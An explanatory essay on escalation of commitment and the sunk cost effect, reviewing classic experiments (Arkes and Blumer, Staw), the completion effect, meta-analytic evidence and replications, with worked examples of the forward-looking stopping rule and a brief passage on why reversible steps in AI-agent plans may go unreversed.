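# Escalation of commitment and sunk costs: why reversible steps often go unreversed

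## Why a step that can be undone may never be undone

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Governments do it with canals and power stations, firms with products, and individuals with jobs and marriages. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, and much of their work concerns sunk costs, which are money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. Steps in a plan can often be reversed if things go wrong, but people may not reverse them. This matters to anyone who approves plans, because reversibility is a tempting reason to approve one.

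A national programme for burying high-level radioactive waste picks a site, digs galleries deep underground, puts sealed packages of waste in them, backfills the galleries and closes the repository, perhaps a century after the first package went in. Engineers know how to reverse each of these steps. Even long after closure they could still recover the waste, though it would be a major undertaking, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011). The agency's working group nonetheless distinguished reversibility, the ability in principle to go back on a decision, from reversal, which is actually going back. For reversal to be a practical possibility, the group wanted a willingness to re-examine old decisions, "hold points" for deliberating about going back, criteria agreed before those points and, in the far future, a society both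 able and willing to dig up the waste.

A step is undone only if somebody notices that it was a mistake, somebody is willing to stop, and somebody has the authority to stop. These may be different people. Statman and Caldwell (1987), in *Applying Behavioral Finance to Capital Budgeting*, retell the case of a floppy disk drive that the Shugart Corporation began developing in 1980. In August 1982 the controller and the vice-president of finance presented the executive staff with an economic case for dropping it. The head of the disk-drive division defended the product, promised lower costs, and won. The vice-president of marketing later called the decision to continue an emotional one that placated the division's people, who would "not have to admit defeat". Shugart gave the drive up in 1983, long after rivals' drives had gone into the computers it had hoped to supply. No technical obstacle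 had kept the company from stopping earlier. The finance staff had noticed the failure and were willing to stop, but they could not end the project alone.

A step is technically reversible if people can undo it at an acceptable cost with the means available. A technically reversible step is de facto irreversible if the people with the power to reverse it are very unlikely to do so. The company did eventually drop Shugart's drive, so it was not quite de facto irreversible, but a reversal that comes a year late has lost much of its value.

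### Sunk costs and the forward-looking rule

The sunk cost effect is a greater tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. This definition is based on *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), which gives the example of two friends with tickets to a football game. One won a free ticket and the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, the friend with the free ticket wants to stay home, but the one who paid insists on going so as not to waste the $12, even though the money is gone either way.

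Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, give a stricter definition. Let a person choose between X and Y after sinking an amount *r* of money, time or effort into X, and let *P*(*r*) be the probability that the person chooses X. The person shows the effect if

*P*(*r*) > *P*(0) for some *r* greater than zero,

provided that *r* does not itself change what the person would get out of X or Y. The proviso does a good deal of work. Somebody who has spent years learning the violin will probably enjoy playing it more than a beginner would, and keeping it up on that account is no sunk cost effect, because the effort bought something that still exists. Ronayne and colleagues also reserve the word "fallacy" for a narrower case, in which the person wrongly believes that X is the better option.

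The sunk cost effect and escalation of commitment overlap but are not the same. A theatre subscriber who goes to more plays because the tickets were expensive shows the sunk cost effect, even though nothing is failing. If Shugart's executives kept the disk drive project going to placate its engineers, that was escalation, but past spending may not have motivated them.

Economists have a standard against which to judge such behaviour, the forward-looking rule: continue only if the expected future benefits minus future costs exceed those of stopping, ignoring past costs. As an inequality, continue only if

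*B*(continue) − *C*(continue) > *B*(stop) − *C*(stop),

where every *B* and *C* is an expected benefit or cost that still lies ahead. Statman and Caldwell state the version that finance textbooks use, with each sum discounted to its present value. Stopping has its own entries, which people easily forget. Selling off equipment brings in a salvage value, and breaking contracts creates closing costs.

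Suppose a firm has spent €8 million on a software system. Finishing it would take another €3 million and has a 20% chance of producing €10 million in benefits, so an expected €2 million. Stopping now would cost €0.5 million in broken contracts and bring in €0.2 million from the sale of equipment. In millions of euros:

Continue: 2 − 3 = −1.0
Stop: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

The firm should stop, because both options lose money but stopping loses less. Neither figure includes the €8 million. The same figures give a stopping threshold, the probability of success below which a decision maker following the rule abandons a plan. Continuing and stopping are equal when 10*p* − 3 = −0.3, so the threshold is 27%. If a manager would carry on at 15%, the rule can't explain that choice.

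Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, built a simulation model of project decisions around the same four quantities, the benefits and costs of completing and of stopping. They deliberately included intangibles such as public embarrassment, which seems right, since embarrassment is a real future harm to the people who would suffer it. But their costs of stopping also include what managers have spent before cancellation. Managers may well think this way, but past spending doesn't belong in the rule.

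### Three reasons why a step stays in place

Imagine looking in on the software firm a year later and finding the project still running. That fact alone does not reveal why.

Stopping may have become expensive. If the staff have moved their customer records into the half-built system, and moving them back would cost a further €1.5 million, stopping is now worth 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8, while continuing is still worth −1.0. The firm then does better to finish the project, even though it loses money. Writers on technology call the extreme form of this lock-in. Bergen, writing on the ethics of nuclear technology, takes from the economist Paul David the idea of micro-irreversibilities, past allocations whose effects can be undone only at some finite and possibly substantial cost. They add up, and each is harder to undo when undoing it means undoing several others. In nuclear waste management they include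 test sites and packaged waste, as well as regulations, habitual methods of assessing risk and the commitments of institutions.

Bergen's criticism of the Nuclear Energy Agency applies to plans in general. The agency asks how a programme could reverse steps within geological disposal, but treats the choice of geological disposal as settled. Bergen would ask instead whether an authorised body could reasonably switch to a different solution if problems arose. A plan can allow each step to be reversed and still leave no reasonable way to make that switch. And once undoing a step costs more than anyone would accept, the step is no longer technically reversible, even if the original plan said it would be.

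Continuing may also have become the better choice. If the firm has its original closing costs but has already paid for most of the remaining work, so that only €1 million is left to spend, continuing is worth 2 − 1 = +1.0, against −0.3 for stopping. Finishing a project can therefore be right even if starting it was a mistake. The stopping threshold has fallen from 27% to 7% without any bias in the calculation, so a manager's willingness to continue against long odds late in a project is weak evidence of irrationality.

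Alternatively, the original figures may still hold, −1.0 against −0.3, but the managers continue because they are unwilling to stop. Only this case is psychological, and it is the one that research on escalation tries to explain. Arkes and Blumer, for instance, suggest that people continue because they don't want to appear wasteful. The label "de facto irreversible" applies both to a firm with good reason to finish and to one whose managers are unwilling to stop, so the label alone does not imply criticism.

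In real disputes people mix these reasons, sometimes within one sentence. When Congress reviewed funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, Senator Sasser argued that terminating it "at this late stage of development" would waste the funds already invested. The late stage could be a good reason to continue if little remained to be paid, but the funds already invested could not. Arkes and Blumer, who quote the speech, concede that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but add that they apparently thought the sunk cost was their most compelling argument.

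EXPO 86, the Vancouver world's fair, is harder to classify. Its organisers first put the cost at $78 million and later budgeted $802 million, with an expected operating deficit of $311 million. In April 1984 Jim Pattison, who chaired the public corporation in charge, advised the premier of British Columbia to cancel unless the building unions quickly accepted a settlement. Pattison estimated that closing at once would mean a write-off of about $80 million plus some lawsuits, against about $950 million if they continued until the end of 1985. The fair went ahead. Bowen and Radzicki note that others have described it as a prototypical case of escalation, but their own account is consistent with each of the three reasons. Stopping would have brought lawsuits, international embarrassment and, Pattison feared, years of damage to the province as a place to invest. A consultant estimated that continuing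 would bring $2.8 billion of economic activity. The premier had also fought two elections since planning began, and many voters were unconvinced that the fair should be a priority. Anyone who calls the decision irrational has to show that the expected harm from stopping and benefit from continuing were not enough to justify it, and the published figures do not settle that.

Investment can continue past the point where benefits equal costs even when nobody makes a decision error. This happens in an earlier version of the simulation, which Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) describe in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*. Overspending is therefore weak evidence that the people who approved it were biased.

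A better check is to imagine a newcomer who takes over the project today, with the same future costs and benefits but no history. The newcomer would also continue if stopping has become too expensive or finishing has become worthwhile, but would stop if only unwillingness to quit keeps the project going. This is an informal version of the comparison between *P*(*r*) and *P*(0). Experimenters can make that comparison by varying the past cost and holding future costs and benefits fixed, but outside the laboratory nobody can observe the same project without the past spending.

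### Where the ideas came from

Psychologists and biologists both wrote about this problem in 1976. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw reported that business students put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. That result has had an uneven record since. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one mixed replication and one failed one. The biologists Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle described what became known as the "Concorde effect", named after the supersonic airliner whose backers kept paying once it was plainly unprofitable.

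The other line of research came from economics. Richard Thaler and a friend had free tickets to a basketball game in Buffalo, 75 minutes' drive away, but stayed at home because of a snowstorm. The friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price. Thaler thought that people do behave this way, but that economic theory made it impossible. He tells the story in an extract published by Chicago Booth, and a version of it appears in his 1980 article on consumer choice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background to Thaler's Nobel prize, describes that article as the first to set out the programme of bringing psychology into economics.

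In a 1992 review of the research, the psychologist Joel Brockner restated the defining features of an escalation situation, which he and Staw had each described in the 1980s. The decision maker has suffered losses so far, has uncertain prospects of doing better, and can choose whether to continue. This uncertainty makes such cases hard to judge. If the managers of the software firm knew the system would fail, continuing would clearly be a mistake. But continuing can look prudent if the chance of success is 20% and people honestly disagree about whether it is really 20% or 30%.

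### Judging a plan before approval

This matters to the approver, the person who authorises a plan, or its next stage, for others or an AI agent to carry out. Approvers usually find out whether a step can be undone. Some national nuclear waste programmes require provisions for retrieving the waste before a repository closes, but the Nuclear Energy Agency notes that their rules require only that retrieval be possible in principle, with no need to demonstrate it.

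Recent figures on AI agents, systems that act through software tools, have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions these agents take, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls, and the researchers could examine them only in isolation, not as parts of longer sequences. The figure therefore covers whether a single action could be undone, but not whether anyone would undo the fifth action in a plan once forty others depended on it. Anthropic also found that 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which suggests that someone could have intervened, but not that they would have noticed a failing plan or wanted to end it.

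Even for a single step, the chance that it can be undone may be much higher than the chance that it will be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if a step turns out badly, there is a 95% chance that undoing it is still feasible. If it is, there is a 70% chance that somebody notices the problem in time, and if they do, a 50% chance that the person with authority agrees to go back. The chance of reversal is then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 33%, whereas an approver who considered only whether the step could be undone would have estimated 95%.

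People who propose plans sometimes understand better than those who approve them that a reversible step may never be reversed. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who explained in 1981 that the trick was to get new plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement knew about it. By the time opponents challenged the licence, builders would have poured so much concrete that no sane person would call a halt. The plan could work even if construction could still be stopped, as long as the people with the power to stop it chose not to because so much had already been built.

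## How costs already paid affect the decision to continue

Arkes and Blumer tested whether past spending by itself keeps a project going by giving two groups of college students in Ohio and Oregon the same decision and mentioning the spending to only one group. That group imagined running an airline company that had invested $10 million in a plane that conventional radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling a plane that also escaped radar and was much faster and far more economical. Of the 48 students, 41 said they would invest the last 10% of the research funds to finish their own plane. The other group read that an employee had proposed spending the last $1 million of the research funds on such a plane, with the same superior rival already on sale. Ten of the 60 students in this group said they would spend it.

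Thus 85% would spend the $1 million to finish a plane, but only 17% would spend it to start one, though the poor prospects looked the same. The gap also appeared when students did not have to imagine themselves in charge. In a version about an "Acme Airline Company", 37 of 58 thought that Acme should finish its plane, while only 2 of 37 thought that it should start one. However, the stories differed in more than past spending. The first plane was also nearly finished, which may explain part of the gap. Arkes and Blumer had other evidence without that problem.

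Arkes and Blumer tested whether the price people paid for a theater season ticket affected how often they used it. Their subjects were the first 60 people to ask for a 1982–83 season ticket at the Ohio University Theater. The seller randomly charged each person the normal $15 or gave a discount of $2 or $7, explained as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought as couples, since couples decide together whether to go, and counted the other 54 people's colour-coded ticket stubs after each performance. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not significant.

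The experiment was well designed, with real money, random prices and months of follow-up, but it provides only weak evidence. Each group had 17 to 19 people. The first-half differences pass the usual 5% test only because Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The differences would not have passed two-tailed tests. Price had no significant effect in the overall analysis across all three prices and both halves of the season. The $7 discount also lowered attendance no more than the $2 discount did, although the people who received it had paid much less.

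Their question about ski trips may not show an effect of sunk costs. You have paid $100 for a weekend in Michigan and $50 for one in Wisconsin, and you expect to enjoy Wisconsin more. You then discover that both trips are on the same weekend and neither ticket can be returned. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan. In a later version, a radio station offers you either trip free, and a travel agent tells you that they are worth $100 and $50. You again expect to enjoy Wisconsin more, yet 44 of 86 students (51%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treated this version as a test of personal involvement and drew no firm conclusion. But it also supplies the missing *P*(0), the choice that people make without any sunk cost, which is almost the same as *P*(*r*). Perhaps many students took the higher price as a sign of a better holiday, even though the question said they would enjoy Wisconsin more.

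### Why money that is gone might still matter

Arkes and Blumer took their first explanation from Thaler, who based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose under risk. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before.

On a simple curve of this shape, losing *x* million dollars causes √*x* units of pain and gaining *x* million brings √*x* units of pleasure. The first million lost causes 1 unit of pain, but the tenth adds only √10 − √9, or about 0.16. Suppose a company that has lost nine million can spend one more for a chance *p* of earning ten, which would bring it back to zero. Under the forward-looking rule, it should go ahead if 10*p* exceeds 1, which means *p* must be above 10%. A manager who still counts from the day the project began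 compares a certain pain of √9 = 3 with a 1 − *p* chance of √10 = 3.16, and goes ahead if *p* is above about 5%. A newcomer offered the same bet, with the same curve but no losses to recover, would be risking one million to come out nine ahead, and would want *p* to be at least 25%.

Thaler's own illustration was the snowstorm. Let *v*(*g*) be the pleasure of the game, *c* the discomfort of the storm in dollars, *p* now the price of the ticket, and *L*(*x*) the pain of losing *x* dollars. A person who has paid for the ticket will go if

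*v*(*g*) − *L*(*c* + *p*) > −*L*(*p*).

The left side is the result of going, and the right side is the result of staying at home with a wasted ticket. This example uses the square-root curve again, now in single dollars, with a storm that is as bad as losing $4 and a game worth 2 units of pleasure. For the friend with the free ticket, going is worth 2 − √4 = 0, the same as staying at home. For the friend who paid $12, going is worth 2 − √16 = −2 and staying is worth −√12, or about −3.46, so that friend goes. The second friend would put up with a storm almost as bad as losing $18 before giving up the game, because the ticket loss has already moved that friend to a flatter part of the curve, where each further dollar of loss hurts less.

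Thaler's explanation works only if the friend who paid adds the storm to the ticket price and feels them as one loss. Someone who accepted that the $12 was gone and considered only what came next would face the same choice as the friend with the free ticket. The explanation therefore also needs the idea of mental accounting, which is that people open an account in their heads when they pay for something and dislike closing it at a loss.

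There is decent evidence that people keep mental accounts. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated 17 well-known problems with about 500 Americans on each, and found clear support for 11. One of the 17, from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), asks people to imagine that they are about to see a play and have lost either their ticket or its price in cash. In the original study, people were less willing to buy a ticket after losing a ticket than after losing the cash. Apparently they count the lost ticket, but not the lost cash, as money spent on the play. Here, though, having already spent money on the play makes them less willing to spend more on it. Mental accounts can therefore push people towards stopping as well as continuing, and the theory does not always predict which.

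Prospect theory has another feature that favours carrying on, the extra weight that people give to certainty. Stopping the plane makes the loss certain, while finishing it leaves some hope, however slight. But as Arkes and Blumer point out, none of this explains why a certain loss should be so hard to accept. Their answer is that stopping amounts to an admission that the money was wasted, which people can avoid by carrying on as though the spending had been sensible. (Self-justification, the wish to defend a decision of one's own, is a close relative of this idea.)

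In one test of the sunk-cost effect, students imagined buying a TV dinner on sale for $3, inviting a friend over, and having to pay $5 for a second, identical dinner. Once both are cooked, the friend calls in sick. The student can eat only one and can't keep the other. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner, and 2 would eat the $3 dinner. The dinners differ only in the price already paid, so the question isolates the effect of past cost about as well as a questionnaire can. The result also suggests that the effect is modest, since three-quarters of the students had no preference.

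In another of their experiments, the wish to avoid waste led people to spend less. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered them a press for $10,000 that was 50% faster than their own and cost half as much to run. Among students who had bought trucks, 49 of 64 accepted, compared with only 43 of 81 among those who had bought a press. Some of the press buyers who declined explained that they already had a good, new, expensive press. An earlier purchase can stop people from switching to something better even when they have no failing project to rescue.

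Arkes returned to the subject of waste in 1996 with an experiment that addresses the problem of the nearly finished plane. This time the company is developing a tent, which is 90% complete, and a rival has a better one. The owner can abandon the tent and sell the cloth, either for scrap or, in the other version of the story, to a roofer who will sew it into a tarpaulin. Past spending, progress and the sale price of the cloth are the same in both versions, yet 88% of the students would finish the tent if the cloth was going for scrap, compared with 66% if it was going to the roofer.

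Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated this and two other experiments from the same article with 659 people online, where Arkes had used about 50 students in each. Reviewers accepted their preregistered plan before any results existed. The tent result held up, but the effect size fell from 0.23 to 0.09. With two groups of equal size, that is a gap of at most nine percentage points, and the confidence interval runs down to zero. Participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. The second result also held up, though the effect size fell from 0.43 to 0.26. People expected a cinema-goer who had turned down a cheap three-film package to be less willing to pay full price for the third film. The third result, that students were more willing to buy new tax software if they got a rebate on last year's obsolete copy, even with the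 final price unchanged, did not hold up. The rebate made almost no difference in the replication, but it also hardly changed how wasteful the purchase seemed, so the failure is not much of a test of the theory.

Wanting to avoid waste seems to be a real but weak motive, and probably not the only one. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a preprint with two pre-registered experiments, people were more likely to persist at a task after putting effort into it, even when stopping would have wasted nothing.

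People might also continue because they come to believe that the project will work. Arkes and Blumer asked new groups of students to estimate the chance that the radar-blank plane would be a financial success. Those with the nearly finished plane said 41% on average, and those with the new proposal said 34%. The higher estimate may lead people to continue, or they may decide to continue and then raise their estimate to justify it. Arkes and Blumer could not tell which. A seven-point difference in estimates could explain the 68-point difference in the share who would invest only if a great many students had a minimum chance of success for investing that fell between 34% and 41%. Part of the difference may also not be an error, because a plane that is 90% built may well have better prospects than one that has only been proposed.

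### Money spent or work nearly done

In the plane scenario, the students who had spent more were also closer to having a plane. Arkes and Blumer recognised part of this problem. For $1 million, these students would get a $10 million plane, while those with the new proposal would get a $1 million plane, which might sound cheap and inferior. So they reran the new proposal with a budget of $10 million. The answers were again 10 in favour and 50 against, and they concluded that past spending made the difference, although the larger budget had also made going ahead ten times as expensive.

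| Students' position | Still to pay | Full cost of the plane | Would invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 90% complete | $1 million | $10 million | 41 of 48 |
| New proposal | $1 million | $1 million | 10 of 60 |
| New proposal, larger budget | $10 million | $10 million | 10 of 60 |
| Newcomer who inherits a plane 90% complete | $1 million | $10 million | no data |

The comparison in the last row would settle whether past spending affected the students' decision. If newcomers who had spent nothing also wanted to finish the plane, past spending would have little to do with it. Neither of the two control groups faced the same future costs and benefits as the students with the nearly finished project.

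The same problem affects an often-cited 1990 result by Howard Garland. He found that willingness to put more money into a project rose in a straight line with the share of the budget already spent, as reported in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014). In an ordinary project, the share of the budget spent is also a fair guide to how much of the work is done, so what looks like a sunk cost effect could reflect progress instead.

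Garland himself came to doubt the first interpretation. In 1993 he and Donald Conlon compared the effects of sunk cost and degree of completion on decisions about a research and development project, and completion seemed to drive further investment. *Too Close to Quit* (Garland and Conlon, 1998) repeated and extended the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion strongly affected how much these people intended to invest, and the usual sunk cost effect did not appear. According to Roth and colleagues, several later researchers, including Boehne and Paese (2000), argued that earlier experiments had often confused sunk cost with completion.

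This influence is the completion effect, a greater willingness to continue because a project is nearly finished, regardless of how much people have spent on it. Two hypothetical software projects, each with a budget of €10 million and ten modules to deliver, show how it can differ from the sunk cost effect. The first has used €9 million and delivered three modules, while the second has used €3 million and delivered nine. The sunk cost effect would make the first project harder to stop, whereas the completion effect would make the second harder to stop.

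The forward-looking rule also favours continuing with the second project, because less remains to be paid for. An experiment can therefore separate spending from progress without showing that anybody is making a mistake. To show a mistake, it would also have to hold the remaining cost fixed and test whether people will pay more for the last tenth of a job than for equally costly and useful work elsewhere. Without that control, a strong completion effect may be partly a preference for finishing things and partly a correct judgement that less remains to be paid.

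A project's cost so far is recorded in the accounts, but "90% complete" is usually an estimate, often made by people who want to continue. If an approver is persuaded by how near the project is to completion, that estimate needs a closer check than the cost figure.

### How large the effect is on average

The dinners, the theatre tickets and the snowstorm do not have this problem, since nobody gets closer to finishing anything. Roth and colleagues therefore sorted the research into decisions about whether to use something already paid for, such as a ticket, and decisions about whether to put more resources into a project that will otherwise yield nothing. They collected experiments from 1976 to 2013 that varied the amount of money sunk. They report 98 effect sizes in their abstract and 100 in their main calculation.

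The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.63. The typical person with high sunk costs leaned towards the paid-for option more than about 69% of people with low sunk costs or none. The average was 0.58 for using something already bought (38 samples, interval 0.36 to 0.80) and 0.44 for investing further (62 samples, interval 0.27 to 0.62). The difference between these two averages could easily be due to chance.

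The second figure is less certain because Roth and colleagues took each effect as the original researchers had reported it. They warn that the results, especially for further investment, may include influences other than sunk costs. Completion could be one of them. Yet the investment studies that hadn't controlled for such influences showed somewhat smaller effects, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.098). Confounding may not have inflated the average, but studies were coded only yes or no for "confounding factors", so we can't tell from this comparison how much completion contributed.

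Unpublished null results could also have inflated the overall average effect. Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 missing studies with null results to bring it down to 0.2. That is somewhat reassuring, but the calculation does not correct for exaggerated effects in the published studies, and the waste experiments suggest that exaggeration is common in the older ones.

When people had already bought something, the effect was weaker if weeks had passed since they paid, but when they were deciding whether to invest further, it was stronger after a long delay. The weaker effect fits the theatre subscribers, whose attendance evened out in the second half of the season. People seem to write off a purchase gradually. If the effect does grow with delay in investment decisions, an approver can't count on the influence of an early payment to fade before the next review point. But a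 project that has run for longer has usually absorbed more money and work, and the researchers say that elapsed time may itself count as a further investment.

Knowing some economics made no significant difference to either kind of decision. Arkes and Blumer had found the same when they asked 181 more students the ski-trip question. About a third of each group chose the more expensive trip, whether they had never taken an economics course, had taken one before, or were taking one that had covered sunk costs that semester.

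Results also vary widely around the averages, and in some experiments the effect is absent or reversed. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game by Friedman and others in which players paid to sail to an island and then dug for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging or leave. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) had participants make an initial investment and then decide whether to make a second one. The larger the first investment, the less likely participants were to continue. The researchers did find the standard bias when they used hypothetical scenarios. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis also used scenarios, so its average may reflect how people respond to a described project more than how they treat one they have paid into. However, among the investment studies that Roth and colleagues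 collected, the few that did not use scenarios showed larger effects.

### Time and mental effort

Much of what people put into a plan is work, and they may not keep track of it as they do money. In 2001 the marketing researcher Dilip Soman reported that they mostly don't, because time is harder to add up than money and can't be stored or replaced. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Soman's experiments with 821 American adults in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*.

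In the first experiment, participants held tickets for a play and a rock concert. They had spent more money or more hours of work on the play ticket, but preferred the concert. The play was chosen by 48% of those who had spent money and 13% of those who had spent hours of work. Soman's original figures were 62% and 5%, so the difference replicated but was smaller. However, the experiment had no group without sunk costs. It may also share the weakness of the ski-trip scenario, because a higher price can suggest a better show, and more hours of work suggest this less strongly.

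The second experiment did include such groups. You are designing a rocket engine for a competition and learn that last year's winner also worked on one. You can finish the engine or switch to a solar-powered pump, and either would take the same further resources. The percentages who stayed with the engine were:

| Resource | Sunk cost, Soman | No sunk cost, Soman | Sunk cost, replication | No sunk cost, replication |
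|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 55 | 24 | 31 | 11 |
| Time | 20 | 19 | 35 | 7 |

Soman had found no effect of time already spent, but Petrov and colleagues found one at least as large as the effect of money, which contradicted the claim the experiment was meant to support. Their result is some of the better evidence that past investment matters in decisions about projects, because the remaining cost is the same for both designs. It doesn't entirely rule out the completion effect, since a person who has already worked on the engine may feel further along with it. Even with time or money sunk, about two-thirds of the participants switched to the pump.

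The effect of past mental effort has been harder to establish. An early experiment suggested that people stick with a product if they had to think hard to choose it, but several direct replications failed. In 2026 Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues tried a different approach in *Throwing good effort after bad*, testing 36 people in a laboratory and then 89 online. Participants accepted or declined small "projects", each of which had a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success and paid a dollar if it succeeded. To carry out a project, they had to solve an arithmetic problem in a few seconds. Some projects then turned out to need a second problem, and participants could continue or give up. They knew that getting the sums right did not affect the chance of success.

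People were much more willing to take on a problem if they had already solved one for the same project. The odds of accepting were about four and a half times as high in the first experiment and about eight times as high in the second. But this comparison has the same flaw as the plane scenario, to a lesser degree. At the first decision, participants knew that a second problem might follow, and in two-thirds of the trials it did. At the second decision, they knew that one more problem would finish the job. People who had already solved a problem therefore had less work left, on average, and the forward-looking rule would also make them more willing to accept. In addition, people who disliked the look of a project had dropped out before the second decision.

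A better test is to compare people who had solved a hard first problem with people who had solved an easier one, because both groups had one problem left. Bogdanov and colleagues found no overall difference between the groups. In both experiments, the harder start made people more likely to continue only when the second problem was also hard. The researchers interpreted this as a sunk-effort effect that grows with the amount of effort invested. They conceded that effort is difficult to separate from time, since hard problems take slightly longer, and that people who have just solved one hard problem may simply feel more confident about the next.

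## Responsibility for the first decision and costs paid by others

In most of these experiments, the person deciding whether to continue had also chosen to start. Only some participants in Barry Staw's 1976 experiment had chosen the original spending, though all of them faced it when deciding whether to continue.

Staw's subjects were 240 undergraduate business students at the University of Illinois, who played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Half of the students looked at ten years of figures and picked the division themselves. The others read that a different financial officer had already picked it. The students then saw another five years of figures, in which either the chosen division returned to profit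 while the other declined, or the reverse. Finally, they divided a further $20 million between the two divisions as they liked, and Staw recorded how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, have since given a version of this case to a language model.

Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13.0 million) if it was failing, but only 46.0% ($9.2 million) if it was doing well. These percentages come from *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993). Students who had inherited the choice gave roughly $9.4 million to a failing division and $8.4 million to a successful one. These two amounts are estimated from Staw's test statistics, assuming his four groups were the same size.

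Armstrong and colleagues point out that the case contains too little information for an economically sound decision, and that a student could defend putting the money in either division. Staw's result therefore compares two groups of students rather than measuring either against a correct amount. The students who inherited the choice represent a newcomer who takes over a project someone else started. Those who made the choice themselves gave a failing division $3.5 million more. This difference is the responsibility effect, the finding that people invest more in a failing course if they chose it themselves.

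### Self-justification

Staw proposed that people who are responsible for a failure want to show, to themselves as much as anyone, that their decision was sensible. Investing more money preserves the chance that it will prove to be. The idea derives from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting beliefs, such as "I am a competent manager" and "I picked the wrong division", and try to resolve the conflict.

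People who inherited a decision have nothing to defend, and neither do people whose own choice is going well. The theory therefore predicts that choosers will give much more money than inheritors after bad results, but little or no more after good ones. In Staw's data, choosers gave about $3.5 million more after bad results and $0.8 million more after good ones. This fits the prediction, but the statistical evidence for it (*p* = 0.019) was weaker than for his other two main findings, that choosers gave more overall and that failing divisions received more than successful ones.

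Prospect theory makes much the same prediction. If people who made the first decision experience the bad figures as their own losses, and people who inherited it do not, the first group should be more willing to gamble on a recovery. Staw's experiment cannot separate this explanation from self-justification.

Managers in real organisations may also escalate for a less psychological reason, to protect their careers. Armstrong and colleagues note that if a manager's career depends on having no failures on record, supporting a bad project until it succeeds can be rational for the manager but irrational for the firm. Staw's students had no careers at the imaginary company, so if they escalated, it was probably for another reason.

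### Repeating Staw's experiment

Researchers have had trouble replicating Staw's result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used a Polish translation of the case. They recruited 425 Polish speakers and kept 365 after dropping those who had finished suspiciously fast or slowly. It made no difference who had made the first choice (*p* = 0.83), and the gap between the two groups was no wider after bad results than after good ones (*p* = 0.70). Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better. The paper mistakenly describes this last result as consistent with Staw, but the students in Staw's study had favoured the failing division.

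A preregistered replication in English had more success. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, gave the original materials to 400 American adults online. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants gave, on average, to the division chosen first, in millions of dollars.

| First choice and its results | Staw's students | Dhanda and colleagues |
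|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| Someone else's choice, bad results | about 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Own choice, good results | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Someone else's choice, good results | about 8.4 | 9.0 |

Choosers again gave more than inheritors, by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is close to Staw's figure. Nearly all the other results differed from Staw's. Failing divisions received less than successful ones, and even the people who had picked the failing division gave most of the new money to the other one. Choosers gave $1.4 million more than inheritors after bad results and $2.5 million more after good ones. The difference between these gaps could be chance (*p* = 0.27), but self-justification predicts a larger gap after bad results. The $1.4 million gap, which is the one that matters for escalation, is also not among the pairwise differences that Dhanda and colleagues report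 as significant.

They nevertheless conclude that their results support self-justification. I. e., people stood by choices of their own that had gone well.

 But a choice that has gone well needs no defence, so this looks more like evidence against the theory than for it.

Much earlier studies had already cast doubt on the finding that people favour failing projects over successful ones. Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's case materials and rewrote the decision as one about advertising or product design. They ran seven comparisons with a total of 365 business students, all of whom had made the first choice. On average, the students reinvested 54% of the money after bad results and 55% after good ones, and the successful division got more in five of the seven comparisons. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used only Staw's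 most extreme condition, in which people had chosen a division that then failed, and also found no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Singers' 96 subjects put 46% of the money into the failing division, compared with 64.8% in Staw's original study.

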